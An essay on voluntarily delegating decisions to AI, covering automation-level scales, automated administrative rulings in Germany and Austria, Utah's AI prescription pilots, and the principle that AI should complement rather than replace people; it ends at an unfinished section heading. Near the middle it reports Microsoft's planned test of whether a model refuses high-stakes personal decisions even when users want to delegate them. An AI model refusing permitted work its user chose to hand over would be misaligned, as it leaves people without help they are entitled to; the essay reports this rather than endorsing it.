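# Choosing to let machines decide: voluntary delegation, human agency and the principle that AI should complement people, not replace them

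## What it means to delegate a decision, and which decisions are routine

Delegating a decision to artificial intelligence (AI) means letting a computer system make a decision that a person or institution would otherwise make, and letting the result stand. Much of this delegation is ordinary. Drivers follow the route that a navigation program picks, email programs discard messages that users never see, and German tax offices may issue assessments that no official has read. In October 2026 the US state of Utah began letting an AI system prescribe acne medicine to patients who have not visited a doctor.

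People chose these arrangements more or less knowingly, which raises three questions. Does a person who voluntarily hands over routine decisions keep their agency, the ability to make choices and carry them out? (Agency is one part of autonomy, a person's capacity to live by values and reasons that are their own.) Can a whole society make such a choice for its members and stand by the results? And do these choices conflict with the complement principle, the widely endorsed view that AI should support human judgment and work, not replace them? It is not obvious how that principle applies to a replacement that people have asked for. The answers depend a good deal on what delegating is and which decisions count as routine.

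### Decision, advice and delegation

A decision settles which of several open options will take effect. A doctor torn between two ointments has not decided until she prescribes one. Advice takes effect only if a person adopts it. Delegating a decision means letting another person or a system make it, and letting it take effect without deciding again oneself. A manager who asks an assistant for a hotel, then compares the hotels herself before booking, has taken advice. If she simply books whatever hotel the assistant names, she has delegated the decision, even if the assistant phrased it as a suggestion.

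*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, uses a richer definition, in which delegation also transfers responsibility and accountability and includes clear roles and a way to establish trust. That is a fair description of delegation done well. The narrower definition leaves open who is responsible for the result, because people often hand over a decision without settling that.

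Advice can be hard to distinguish from delegation in practice. Schufa, a German company, sells scores that predict whether a person will repay a loan, and banks use them when deciding whether to lend. The European Court of Justice held that the score is itself an automated decision, of a kind that EU data protection law prohibits in principle, wherever it significantly determines a bank's refusal. *Germany* (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, 2026), a survey of automated administration in that country, reports the objection that, although one can establish whether a human took part, how heavily the human relied on the score is a matter of degree and hard to prove. That is a fair point about evidence, but the court seems right on the substance, since a clerk who has never departed from the score adds only a signature. The survey describes a similar risk among civil servants, who may stop using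 the discretion that the law gives them and accept an algorithm's recommendation uncritically, so that an authority can delegate a decision without anyone having chosen to do so.

### From suggesting to acting unasked

Since the 1970s, engineers have described the steps between a system that suggests actions and one that acts on its own. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) set out ten levels of automation for undersea vehicles that an operator steers remotely while a computer does part of the work. According to the later textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the levels were a reply to the popular notion that a system is either automated or not. They are listed below in the form now generally used, with everyday examples added.

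| Level | What the computer does | Everyday case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Choosing a road from memory |
| 2–3 | Lists all the options, or narrows them to a few | A travel site that shows every flight, or the three cheapest |
| 4 | Suggests one option | A navigation program that proposes a route |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | A phone that pays a bill once its owner taps "confirm" |
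| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes it within a set time | An update that installs overnight unless the owner postpones it |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | A bank's system that blocks a suspicious card payment and texts the cardholder |
| 8–9 | Acts, and informs the person only on request (8) or only if the computer so decides (9) | A spam filter, whose work the owner sees only by opening the folder |
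| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | An airbag |

Up to level 5, nothing happens until a person agrees, so the system only gives advice. From level 7 upwards, the system makes the decision. Level 6 is harder to classify, because an owner who reads the notice and lets the update go ahead has arguably decided, while an owner who is asleep has delegated. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in how much the person finds out afterwards, which matters little at the time but a great deal once somebody wants to correct or reverse the decision.

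A single scale can't show that a machine may do much of one part of a task and little of another. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work into four functions, each of which can be automated to a different level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. They thought the choice of levels important because automation changes what people do as well as taking work off them. *Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (2022) places a standard example, the cockpit alarm that calls "pull up!", at level 4 for selecting a decision, since it suggests one action and leaves the controls to the pilot. The same paper describes a tool for executive coaches that picks out unusual behaviour in the client entirely by itself, which is level 10 for both information functions.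 It does nothing more, so the coach has to work out what the cue means and whether to ask about it. Only selecting is a decision in the sense defined above, but a person who selects from what a machine has gathered and ranked is working with material they did not choose.

Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than anyone expected. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist who quotes the remark in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), finds the scale "mind-limiting" because its single line makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control. He puts automation and control on separate axes and wants designers to aim high on both. A modern camera offers both, since it sets focus and exposure automatically while the photographer frames the shot and can override either setting. For AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with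 tools such as a web browser, newer scales describe the user's role. The five levels in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) start with the user as an operator who directs every action, followed by a collaborator, a consultant, an approver whom the agent approaches only in specified risky situations, and finally an observer. An approver may well delegate all but three or four of the decisions in a task.

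### Five marks of a routine decision

Arguments for delegation usually begin with routine decisions. Calling a decision routine suggests that it comes up often, its stakes are low, its aims are settled, it leaves no room for discretion, and mistakes are easy to correct. Reordering printer paper for an office meets all five conditions, but many other decisions called routine do not.

A driver's choice of route has four features of a routine decision: it recurs daily, a poor choice wastes some minutes, the aim is to arrive, and the driver can turn round at the next junction. But it involves a lot of discretion, since nobody can tell the driver that taking the coast road was wrong. Conn (2017), in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, contrasts this with letting the car pick the destination. That choice comes up about as often, and a poor one may do as little harm, but Conn doubts that people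 would want the car to make it. The difference is that the driver sets the purpose of the trip by choosing the destination, and the route only serves that purpose.

Renewing a prescription looks routine by almost any measure. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* concerns an earlier pilot in the state, in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions that doctors have already written. The office describes these renewals as routine, guideline-based and repetitive. Drug Topics (2026) printed the objection that the system, unlike a pharmacist, cannot measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Although renewals are frequent and their aim is settled, something may have changed for a particular patient that the record doesn't show. A mistaken renewal is then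 hard to correct in time, because nobody knows of the mistake until the patient is ill.

Eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter in April 2026 that urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately and complained that nobody had consulted the board. The state replied a day later, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), that it valued the members' clinical expertise and would try to address their concerns. It kept the programme but dropped two drugs from the list. The two sides disagreed about safety and, more fundamentally, about whether a renewal is a routine decision or a routine act that depends on a clinical judgment.

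A ruling on a benefit claim is routine in some respects and not in others, partly depending on whose point of view one takes. The office makes thousands of these rulings, but a claimant may face one only once in several years, and it may determine whether they can pay the rent. Even when the rule leaves no discretion, as when a family either qualifies for child benefit or does not, the facts about the family may be in dispute. German social law permits full automation of such rulings unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case. It also requires the office to consider relevant facts that the claimant supplies and that the automatic procedure would miss, as Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer explain. That is a sensible response, but it relies on claimants knowing which of their facts are unusual.

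Frequency is the weakest mark of a routine decision in these cases. It makes delegation more worthwhile and lets people measure how often a system errs, but it does not make any single decision safe to hand over. Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a task that bear on how to delegate it, and frequency is not among them. Low stakes correspond to low "criticality" in their list, and settled aims correspond roughly to low "subjectivity", the extent to which success is a matter of preference. They divide correctability into verifiability, which is how easily one can check a result, and reversibility, which is how far one can undo it. The division is useful because a sent email is easy to check but impossible to recall, while the lisinopril renewal is easy to cancel but hard to check.

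### Absence of discretion as a legal test

German law has mainly used discretion to distinguish routine decisions from others. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, which dates from 2017 and is reproduced in Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, lets an authority issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits it and there is neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation. Discretion (*Ermessen*) means that the official may choose among several lawful outcomes once a case meets the conditions of the rule. A margin of appreciation (*Beurteilungsspielraum*) is latitude in judging whether the case meets those conditions, which the courts review only in part. Because a legal provision is required, the legislature chooses which procedures may be automated, rather than the authority that would save money by automating them.

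Few procedures have qualified for full automation. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer name vehicle registration and the notice demanding the public broadcasting fee. The fee is a good example because the sum is fixed and broadcasters only have to establish who owes it. The provision that lets them automate these notices, *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, contains the same two exclusions.

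The absence of discretion is an unreliable test of whether a decision is routine, because it includes some decisions that are not routine and excludes some that are. Some rules leave the official no choice of outcome but depend on a phrase such as "prevailing public interest", and Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report that legal scholars think algorithms cannot apply such phrases. In other cases an official has discretion in law but only one defensible outcome in practice, and automation may then be lawful. The choice of route is a similar example outside the law. The absence of discretion seems to be a proxy for two other features, settled aims and a result that can be checked, so the definition can leave it out. A routine decision is a frequent decision of a known kind, with settled aims and limited stakes, which people can check and correct afterwards.

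Lawmakers have recently moved in the same direction, though for reasons of cost and speed. On 23 September 2026 the Austrian National Council, the lower house of parliament, voted to permit fully automated rulings, according to APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026). The law covers even cases that involve discretion, according to Heute's *KI statt Beamte*, and relies on correction as the safeguard. Recipients of an automated ruling have two weeks to object and need not give reasons. An objection cancels the ruling retroactively, and the authority must then issue a new one. Officials must also be able to intervene at any time. Alexander Pröll, the state secretary responsible, told a parliamentary committee that only mass procedures such as uniform grant applications would qualify, not individual building permits, according to APA-OTS's *KI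 in der Verwaltung* (2026). The right to have a ruling cancelled on demand is a very strong safeguard, provided that the recipient notices the mistake within the two weeks.

Bavaria's parliament has gone further and voted to let AI make discretionary decisions in administrative procedures of every kind. The minister in charge, Florian Herrmann, named simple building permits among the most sensible first uses, according to the Bayerische Staatszeitung, though a neighbouring government gives building permits as an example of decisions too individual to automate. A federal draft would replace the test in section 35a with a looser one. According to Presse Augsburg's *BMI plant Genehmigungsfiktion nach drei Monaten*, each authority could, without a special law, decide to automate unless the case gives reason for an official to handle it. Such reasons include a well-founded request from the applicant,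 a serious effect on fundamental rights, and a complex balancing of interests.

### Calculation and judgment

In the Bavarian debate, the Social Democrat Horst Arnold objected that citizens need decisions made with understanding, not the results of a calculation. Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, had drawn a similar distinction between deciding and choosing in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). Deciding, in his usage, is computation. A procedure yields the answer from criteria and data, and one can ultimately program that procedure. Choosing is the product of judgment, which draws on a person's values and experience of human life. (The word "decision" as defined above covers both.) Weizenbaum held that people ought not to give certain tasks, such as those of a judge or a psychiatrist, to a computer even if it could perform them.

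Part of Weizenbaum's distinction between deciding and choosing is out of date. In 1976 it was natural to suppose that computers only followed rules a programmer had spelled out, and so could calculate but not judge. Current AI systems learn from examples and can weigh considerations that nobody has written down, and one of them could probably give a grant office a reasoned assessment that reads like an official's. The rest of the distinction has held up better. Once someone has fixed the aims, working out what serves them is deciding in Weizenbaum's sense, however clever the method, and fixing the aims is choosing. This matches the earlier distinction between route and destination, and it explains why settled aims matter more than the other marks of a routine decision. Herrmann replied to his critics that people are fallible too and make decisions that do not survive in court. That is a reasonable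 answer about the quality of decisions, but it does not address Weizenbaum's objection, which would apply even to a computer that made no mistakes.

### Greene's difficulty

A person who delegates only routine decisions must be able to keep the rest. In 2017, Conn asked several researchers about the principle that humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems, which is one of the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, a set of guidelines for the field. Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, wondered at first what could violate it, since people make AI systems and in some sense delegate to them whatever they decide. He took the principle to mean that people should have decided which decisions the machines make. This is easy enough with a walking robot, because the person in charge has accepted that the robot will choose where each foot lands, so long as no step conflicts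 with a higher-level command.

Delegation becomes a problem when a system can act in open-ended ways. "How do you delegate anything without delegating everything?" Greene asked. He compared such a system to an employee whose boss tells them to figure out a problem, without adding that they must not murder anybody, break the law or spend all the company's money on one small matter. The arrangement depends on these loose, unspoken limits.

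A route planner can only plan routes, so it doesn't need unspoken limits on what it may do. An AI agent with an email account and a credit card can do much more, so whoever tells it to arrange a trip also hands over, without listing them, the decisions about how much is too much to spend, whom to write to, and when to stop and ask.

Tomašev and colleagues want agents to notice when a permissible request is ambiguous in its context, and then to challenge it or turn to a person. They use the term "zone of indifference", from the study of organisations, for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without reflection. In present systems, they argue, safety training and standing instructions fix this zone, and any request that breaks no hard rule goes through. Such checks matter most when one agent passes work to another, because small misunderstandings can be passed on too. The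 proposal would help, but the agent would still judge what is ambiguous, so it would keep some of the open-ended discretion that worried Greene. A blunter remedy is to remove that flexibility and restrict the system to a short written list of what it may do.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health, a New York company, began offering AI-generated acne prescriptions in Utah under a one-year pilot. For about $5 a month, patients can scan their faces with the company's app and fill in a medical history. The system grades the acne, chooses a treatment based on the grade and the medical history, and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. It can choose from eight topical medicines, such as creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*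 lists exclusions including severe acne, oral drugs, pregnancy and a weakened immune system. Only adults can take part.

Physicians reduce their review in stages. A physician reviews every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out, and every prescription for the next 400 patients afterwards. After that, a physician checks only a sample. HealthDay describes a monthly sample of at least 10% of prescriptions, while KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* describes a weekly sample. On the ten-level scale, the system starts at level 5, where it gives advice, and moves to level 7 with the 101st patient, when delegation begins. In the last stage it is near level 8, because a physician learns of a particular prescription only if it is in the sample. Every prescription carries a clinician's name, although no clinician writes it.

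The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) criticised this design in May, before the acne pilot, arguing that it makes human review episodic instead of continuous. The criticism is partly right. If one prescription in a hundred were wrong, a thousand prescriptions would contain ten errors, and reviewing a 10% sample would catch one of them on average. Over time, this would show that the error rate is too high, but it would do little for the other nine patients. They would depend on the weekly check-ins in the app, the clinicians whom the company keeps available around the clock, and the mildness of the drugs, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling.

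| Decision | Who makes it once the pilot is in its last stage | Delegated or kept |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a patient's case is suitable for the app | The AI system, which refers the patient to a physician if its confidence is low | Delegated |
| Which of the eight medicines to prescribe | The AI system | Delegated |
| Which medicines to list and which patients to exclude | The state and the company, in their agreement | Kept |
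| How to treat severe acne, and whether to give drugs by mouth | Clinicians | Kept |
| Whether to enrol, and whether to use the medicine | The patient | Kept |
| Whether to renew or end the pilot | The state | Kept |

Several parties chose to let Nolla's AI system prescribe acne treatments in Utah. The state's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it adjust an existing rule for one AI product for a limited, supervised period, as the office's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain. Nolla applied, and the state set aside the law that requires a licensed prescriber. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Zach Boyd, who directs the office, attributed the interest in AI to the shortage of health workers, long waits and high prices. The licensing board, which had protested in April that nobody had consulted it, took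 part this time, and a physician it chose oversees the reviews. Each patient then decides whether to sign up. According to KDXU, Nolla puts the average wait for a dermatologist in Utah at 61 days and says its system complements doctors by handling routine cases for them. However, for patients the system accepts after the first hundred, no person decides on the prescription before it goes out.

The short list resolves Greene's difficulty for treatment, because the system can prescribe only eight medicines. Some of the difficulty remains in the first row of the table. Picking a cream for mild acne is routine by every part of the definition. Establishing that the patient has mild acne, and not a rarer condition that resembles it in a photograph, is less routine, and the system does that too. German tax offices delegate a similar sorting decision to risk-management software, which picks out anomalous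 returns for officials to examine. Officials also pull returns at random, and the tax form has a section where any taxpayer can ask for a human to look at the case.

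## The principle that AI should complement people, not replace them

Nolla's acne system complements dermatologists by relieving them of routine cases, but it also replaces them in those cases. Whether this conflicts with the complement principle depends on what the principle is meant to protect, and the people who have stated it wanted to protect different things.

### From a forecast to a principle

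The idea began as a forecast about how people would use computers. The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider recorded how he spent his working hours and found that he used about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time preparing to think, for instance by finding data and plotting graphs. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) he proposed a partnership in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), the engineer Douglas Engelbart similarly aimed to increase a person's ability to understand and solve complex problems.

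Neither of them objected to replacement. Licklider conceded that machines alone might dominate thinking in the distant future, and he expected the partnership to last until then, perhaps 10 years or perhaps 500. His division of labour suited the computers of 1960, which did little besides calculate quickly. His argument cannot by itself justify the same division for systems that also form hypotheses and judge results, so the modern principle needs a separate justification.

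### What must not be replaced

The law professor Frank Pasquale gives a well-known version of the principle in *The New Laws of Robotics*, an extract from his 2020 book: "Robotic systems and AI should complement professionals, not replace them." He specifies "professionals" because he wants technology to support jobs that are, or ought to be, fulfilling vocations. He bases the law on the importance of meaningful work to people's self-worth and to the governance of communities. He accepts machines taking over dangerous or degrading work, such as meatcutting, provided that the workers get fair compensation and help moving to another role, but he has reservations about robotic day care.

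Pasquale does not think that protecting somebody's income is enough reason to stop AI. In Pasquale and Vaheesan's interview *Automation of Labor, Labor of Automation*, he says that a teacher who wanted to stop educational AI merely to keep her salary would have no better case than the drivers of horse-drawn carriages had against cars. Her better arguments are that she knows her students and is on hand when a program grades a test badly. He expects teachers to stand between students and educational AI as doctors stand between patients and prescription drugs. In 2020 he could also say that no AI was nearly as competent as an average teacher, but that argument is much weaker now. The comparison with doctors is weaker too, since Utah has begun to remove doctors from that role for a few drugs.

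In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argued that medical schools should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. In *Humanizing Automation*, a review of Pasquale's book in Issues in Science and Technology, Ben Shneiderman replies that radiologists do much more than search for tumours. That is a good reason not to confuse one task with a whole profession, but it depends on what machines cannot yet do, so it would weaken with each new task they learned. Pasquale's appeal to meaningful work does not have this weakness, because work can be meaningful to a person even if a machine would do it better.

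The European Commission's expert group on AI, in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), derived the principle from respect for human autonomy. It wanted designers to make systems that "augment, complement and empower human cognitive, social and cultural skills", and to divide work between people and machines so that people keep a meaningful opportunity to choose. The group was therefore protecting skills and choice more than jobs, although it also hoped for meaningful work. It thought that having a person take part in every decision was often neither possible nor desirable. One alternative it described is a person "in command", who decides whether, when and how to use a system.

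The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note that two church departments wrote and Pope Francis approved, is broader. It says that AI should "assist, not replace, human judgment", that technological progress should not aim to replace more and more human work, and that AI should complement human intelligence "rather than replace its richness". This richness includes bodily experience, relationships and conscience. The Vatican does not believe that a machine could have any of these, so it must fear that people will stop using or valuing them. It calls this danger "digital reductionism", in which people forget whatever a computer cannot quantify.

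The Vatican allows people to delegate most decisions to AI and holds those who follow an AI system's results responsible for the power they have delegated. It makes an exception for medicine, saying that decisions about a patient's treatment "should never be delegated to AI". Nolla's pilot breaks that rule, even if the cream is mild and the patient is willing.

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct to govern its own models. Its overriding objective is that people keep meaningful control over AI, according to ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*. Models must let people interrupt, correct or shut them down. They may not set their own goals or keep working after their authorisation expires, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026). An insurer could meet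 all these requirements and still dismiss its claims clerks and have such a model settle every claim.

Yet Microsoft goes beyond requiring that people stay in control. Its planned tests include whether a model refuses to make or carry out a high-stakes personal decision for a user, according to InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026). A model that passes would refuse even when the user wants to delegate the decision. Microsoft has not yet trained any model on its Code and expects a revised version to guide development from 2027.

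### UNESCO on ceding control

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021), which asks member states to apply it voluntarily, has the passage most directly relevant to cases where people choose to be replaced. Under the heading of human oversight, UNESCO accepts that people will sometimes choose to rely on AI systems because they are effective, and says that "the decision to cede control in limited contexts remains that of humans". It adds that people can use AI both to decide and to act, but an AI system can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability.

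This passage predicts that people will want to cede control and leaves the decision to them. It does not explicitly permit them to do so, but it presupposes that ceding control is sometimes acceptable, since reserving to people a decision they were not allowed to take would make little sense. "Cede" also goes well beyond taking advice. Responsibility has to stay human, but UNESCO is fairly flexible about who holds it. States should always be able to attribute it to a physical person or an existing legal entity, so a company can be responsible for a decision that none of its employees has looked at.

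UNESCO does not define "limited contexts", but it says that "as a rule" people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI. A separate paragraph on proportionality requires "final human determination" for such decisions and for any whose effects are irreversible or hard to reverse. The two provisions do not quite agree, because only the first leaves room for exceptions. Somebody might want an exception for an implanted defibrillator, which has seconds to decide whether to shock a failing heart.

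Nolla's acne creams seem to fall within these limits. Renewing blood-pressure drugs is more doubtful, because a mistake may be hard to reverse in time.

The larger gap is that UNESCO does not say which "humans" can make the decision to cede control. They could be a patient, a hospital or a parliament. UNESCO does give some protection to people who did not choose to cede control. They should know when a decision rests on an algorithm, and where it affects their rights, they should have access to the reasons and be able to put their case to a member of staff who can correct it. UNESCO also wants the use of AI to remain optional. These safeguards help, but being able to appeal against an automated ruling does not mean that a claimant chose to have one.

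### A ban, a default or a rule about who decides

The complement principle has three possible readings. It could be a ban on replacing people with AI, even when the people concerned agree to it. It could be a default, under which people should prefer AI that supports human judgment and work unless they have good reasons for another arrangement. Or it could be only a rule about who decides, which would allow AI to take over anything people choose to hand over.

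| Source | What must stay with people | Closest reading |
|---|---|---|
| Pasquale | Fulfilling professional work | A default, which does not cover dangerous or degrading work |
| EU expert group | Skills and the opportunity to choose | A default for designers, combined with a rule about who decides |
| UNESCO | Responsibility, and the last word on decisions that are hard to reverse | A rule about who decides, with a near-ban at the limits |
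| Vatican | Judgment, work, and intelligence in its full sense | A default, with a ban for medical treatment |
| Microsoft | Control over AI systems | A rule about who decides, except for high-stakes personal decisions |

The three readings lead to different conclusions when everyone affected has knowingly chosen a replacement. Suppose thirty households own a building together. For years one of the owners, a retired bookkeeper, has approved small repairs. She wants to stop and nobody wants to take over, so all thirty households vote to let an AI system approve repairs of up to €300. They know it will sometimes refuse a repair she would have allowed, and they can cancel the arrangement at the end of any month. They also ask the local plumber, who has no objection.

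A ban would forbid this, so anyone defending it has to explain who is wronged. The most promising answer is that some decisions are owed to a person by another person, so a machine is not a fit substitute even if everyone agrees to it. A defendant awaiting a sentence may well have such a claim, and the Vatican thinks a patient does. The claim is hard to take seriously when the decision is about a dripping tap. None of the five texts contains a general ban, which would also rule out Pasquale's robotic meatcutters.

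A default allows the arrangement if the reasons are good enough. The vote is surely one of them, because much of what the default protects, such as an interest in one's own work and choices, belongs to the people voting. But the vote alone is not enough. If a cheaper program could prepare the requests so that a volunteer could approve them in five minutes a week, the default would favour that program, and the households would need a reason to reject it. Under a rule about who decides, they would not need a reason, as long as they kept their meta-autonomy, the power to decide which decisions to delegate and to take them back.

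That rule forbids nothing unless it specifies whose choice counts, because somebody always decides to install the machine. Greene was initially puzzled by the Asilomar principle for the same reason. A landlord who imposed the same system on thirty tenants would satisfy the rule, and so would directors who dismissed a company's whole staff. The obvious people to choose are those who bear the consequences, but the rule then becomes quite demanding, because outside invented examples one can rarely ask the plumber.

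### Four reasons, when the choice is free

Defenders of the principle appeal to agency, accountability, the quality of decisions, and the distribution of income and power. When people freely choose to let a machine decide, some of these reasons weaken much more than others.

Voluntary delegation most weakens the argument from agency. A person who chooses to hand a chore to a machine is exercising control over her life, unlike a clerk whose employer replaces her with one. There is still a worry about later effects, such as the loss of skills that people would need to reverse their decision. The Vatican warns users not to become overly dependent on AI for their decisions, and, according to InfoCom, Microsoft wants its models to discourage excessive dependence. Both concerns apply to people who use AI willingly.

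Accountability remains just as strong a reason for the principle when people choose to delegate. The thirty households may agree in advance who pays if the system refuses a repair and a ceiling collapses, but voting to use the system does not settle who pays, and a visitor under the ceiling has not agreed to anything. Accountability requires that somebody answer for the results, but not that a person make each decision. Even this may be difficult if there is a responsibility gap, where no person can fairly be held responsible for the harm.

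If a person and an AI system together decide better than the system alone, leaving the person out makes the decisions worse, even if everyone willingly agreed to it. People may still prefer a slightly worse decision that is faster or cheaper, at least when they bear the consequences themselves. Where the system decides better alone, the same reasoning favors replacing the person.

The distribution of income and power is a separate issue, because a voluntary arrangement between two parties can change what a third can earn. The size of that change depends on whether the machine replaces a task or a person.

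### The washing machine

A washing machine replaces a task almost completely. Its owner loads it, picks a programme and goes away, and hardly anyone misses scrubbing clothes by hand. The machine still complements people if we consider the owner rather than the task, because she decides what to wash and when, and has time for something else.

The washing machine freed its owners from a chore, but it made laundresses unnecessary to the households that had paid them. A machine replaces a task when it does work that a person used to do. It replaces a person when others no longer need them at all in the arrangement, so that they lose the income and influence that came with being needed. One machine can replace a task for its owner and also replace somebody else.

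Even the owner of a machine does not automatically gain free time from it. Historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan's *More Work for Mother* (1983) argues that household appliances saved American housewives less time than one would expect, partly because standards of cleanliness rose and partly because housewives took over work that servants and laundresses had done. The machines made washing easier, but the household's expectations determined who gained free time.

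The same is true of paid work. If a doctor spends 20 minutes of each appointment on diagnosis and another 20 on explanation and treatment, she can see 12 patients in an eight-hour day. If an AI system takes over the diagnosis, she can see 24. The clinic then keeps all its doctors and treats twice as many people if enough patients are waiting, but it needs only half as many doctors if the number of patients stays the same. Whether software that takes over a task also replaces people therefore depends on the demand for their work. Utah's long waits for a dermatologist suggest that its doctors are unlikely to lose their jobs this way for now.

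### The Turing Trap and the reply to it

In economics, a machine complements workers if it makes their labour more valuable, and substitutes for them if it makes their labour less valuable. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson used this distinction in *The Turing Trap* (2022) to argue against trying to build machines that match human abilities. The title refers to Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation.

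Brynjolfsson argues that workers whom a machine makes more productive can insist on a share of the extra value because they remain indispensable. Workers whom it can replace lack that bargaining power, so the gains go to whoever owns the machine. People also have some power over how others use a skill that exists only in their heads, but a company that has put the skill into software can make the decisions centrally. People who lose their economic power in this way are likely to lose political influence too, and without it they are trapped, because they cannot change how society shares the gains.

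He also thinks that building machines to imitate people is a poor way to become rich. If an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every job of the time, the Greeks would have had a great deal of leisure, but no vaccines or aeroplanes. Most of the improvement since then has come from doing new things. Brynjolfsson accepts that automation often raises productivity, and objects only that incentives favour it too much. Researchers like to measure machines against people, managers find it easier to replace a worker with a machine than to redesign the work, and the United States taxes capital more lightly than labour.

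Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, economists at the University of Toronto, replied in *Do We Want Less Automation?* (2023) that automating one person's task can complement another person's work. London's taxi drivers spent years memorising the city's streets. Navigation software automated that skill, which made it less valuable but allowed many people who did not know the streets to work as drivers. Automated diagnosis might similarly allow nurses to do work that now requires a doctor. Such tools can reduce inequality, because the skills they replace are often scarce and well paid. An engineer who sets out to automate may therefore help more workers than one who sets out to assist an expert.

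The reply is convincing against sorting inventions into good and bad by whether they imitate people. Navigation software substituted for some drivers and complemented others, and classifying it as one type or the other would not have shown which effect mattered more. But the reply holds only if people still have some other task for the automated one to complement. A driverless car takes over both the navigation and the driving, so the newcomers lose their work along with the taxi drivers. Brynjolfsson's argument becomes stronger as fewer such tasks remain, which is the situation that worried him.

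Some people would welcome that situation. The founders of Mechanize, an American start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, argued in *The future of AI is already written* (2025) that companies will inevitably build systems that fully replace human labour, because they will be far more useful than tools that need a person to operate them. The founders expect enormous gains in living standards. This is the strongest case against the complement principle, since a society that insisted on keeping people in the work would give up medicines and goods that everyone wants. If wages fell, people could still live on dividends, rents or public benefits.

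If AI replaced workers, the many people who own no shares or land would depend on others' willingness to pay them benefits. The Vatican sees a "substantial risk of disproportionate benefit for the few" in replacing workers, and experts on AI risk share at least part of this concern. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compared the public documents of 200 of the world's largest companies with the judgments of 272 such experts. The experts ranked the concentration of power among those who control advanced AI as one of the five most severe risks, yet almost no company acknowledged it. Companies may recognise the risk without saying so publicly. But they will make many of the decisions to replace people, and there is little public sign that they consider this effect when they do.

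If everyone affected agreed, part of the objection would disappear, because nobody would have imposed the new distribution of income on the people who lose by it, but the problem of power would remain. Workers who accept replacement in return for a share of the profits make that bargain while their employer still needs them. If the employer later cuts the share, they can no longer threaten to stop working. Before they agree, they would be wise to obtain something that does not depend on being needed, such as company shares in their own names or a legally enforceable right.

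## Whether delegating by choice preserves autonomy

The philosopher Carina Prunkl argues that people who freely hand a chore to a machine keep their autonomy. Her argument succeeds for chores, but it is weaker when delegating gradually changes a person's skills or values, or when people delegate decisions about what to want and what else to delegate.

### Authenticity and agency

*Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* (Prunkl, 2022) divides autonomy, the capacity to live by one's own values and reasons, into authenticity and agency. Authenticity means that a person's beliefs, values and motives are her own, not the product of manipulation or other distorting influences. Agency means that she can act on them, which requires meaningful options. If a man gambles because an app has exploited his loneliness, he lacks authenticity even though he can place any bet he likes. A woman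 who has always wanted to be a nurse but cannot borrow the money to train lacks agency, although the ambition is her own.

Authenticity is harder to establish, because outside influences shape everyone's values. Prunkl draws on a test proposed by the philosopher John Christman, under which a desire is authentic if the person would not feel alienated from it after critical reflection. She infers that finding out whether a system manipulates its users requires asking whether they endorse their decisions after reflection, not just observing what they do. The gambler's wish to bet fails the test if he looks back on how the app drew him in and feels that the wish was never really his.

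Engineers also call a machine "autonomous" when it works without a human operator, but the resemblance to human autonomy is superficial, as Prunkl argues in *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the ‘autonomy’ of AI systems?* A robot vacuum cleaner has no values to live by, and its independence is useful only for cleaning floors. Machines can gain this kind of autonomy without reducing ours, although people sometimes write as if they could not. The owner loses no autonomy when her vacuum cleaner runs unsupervised. A bank clerk can limit the would-be nurse's autonomy with only a rubber stamp, by denying her the loan. Prunkl argues that the risks come mainly from how people use a system and in what setting, not from its independence.

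### Sarah's shopping

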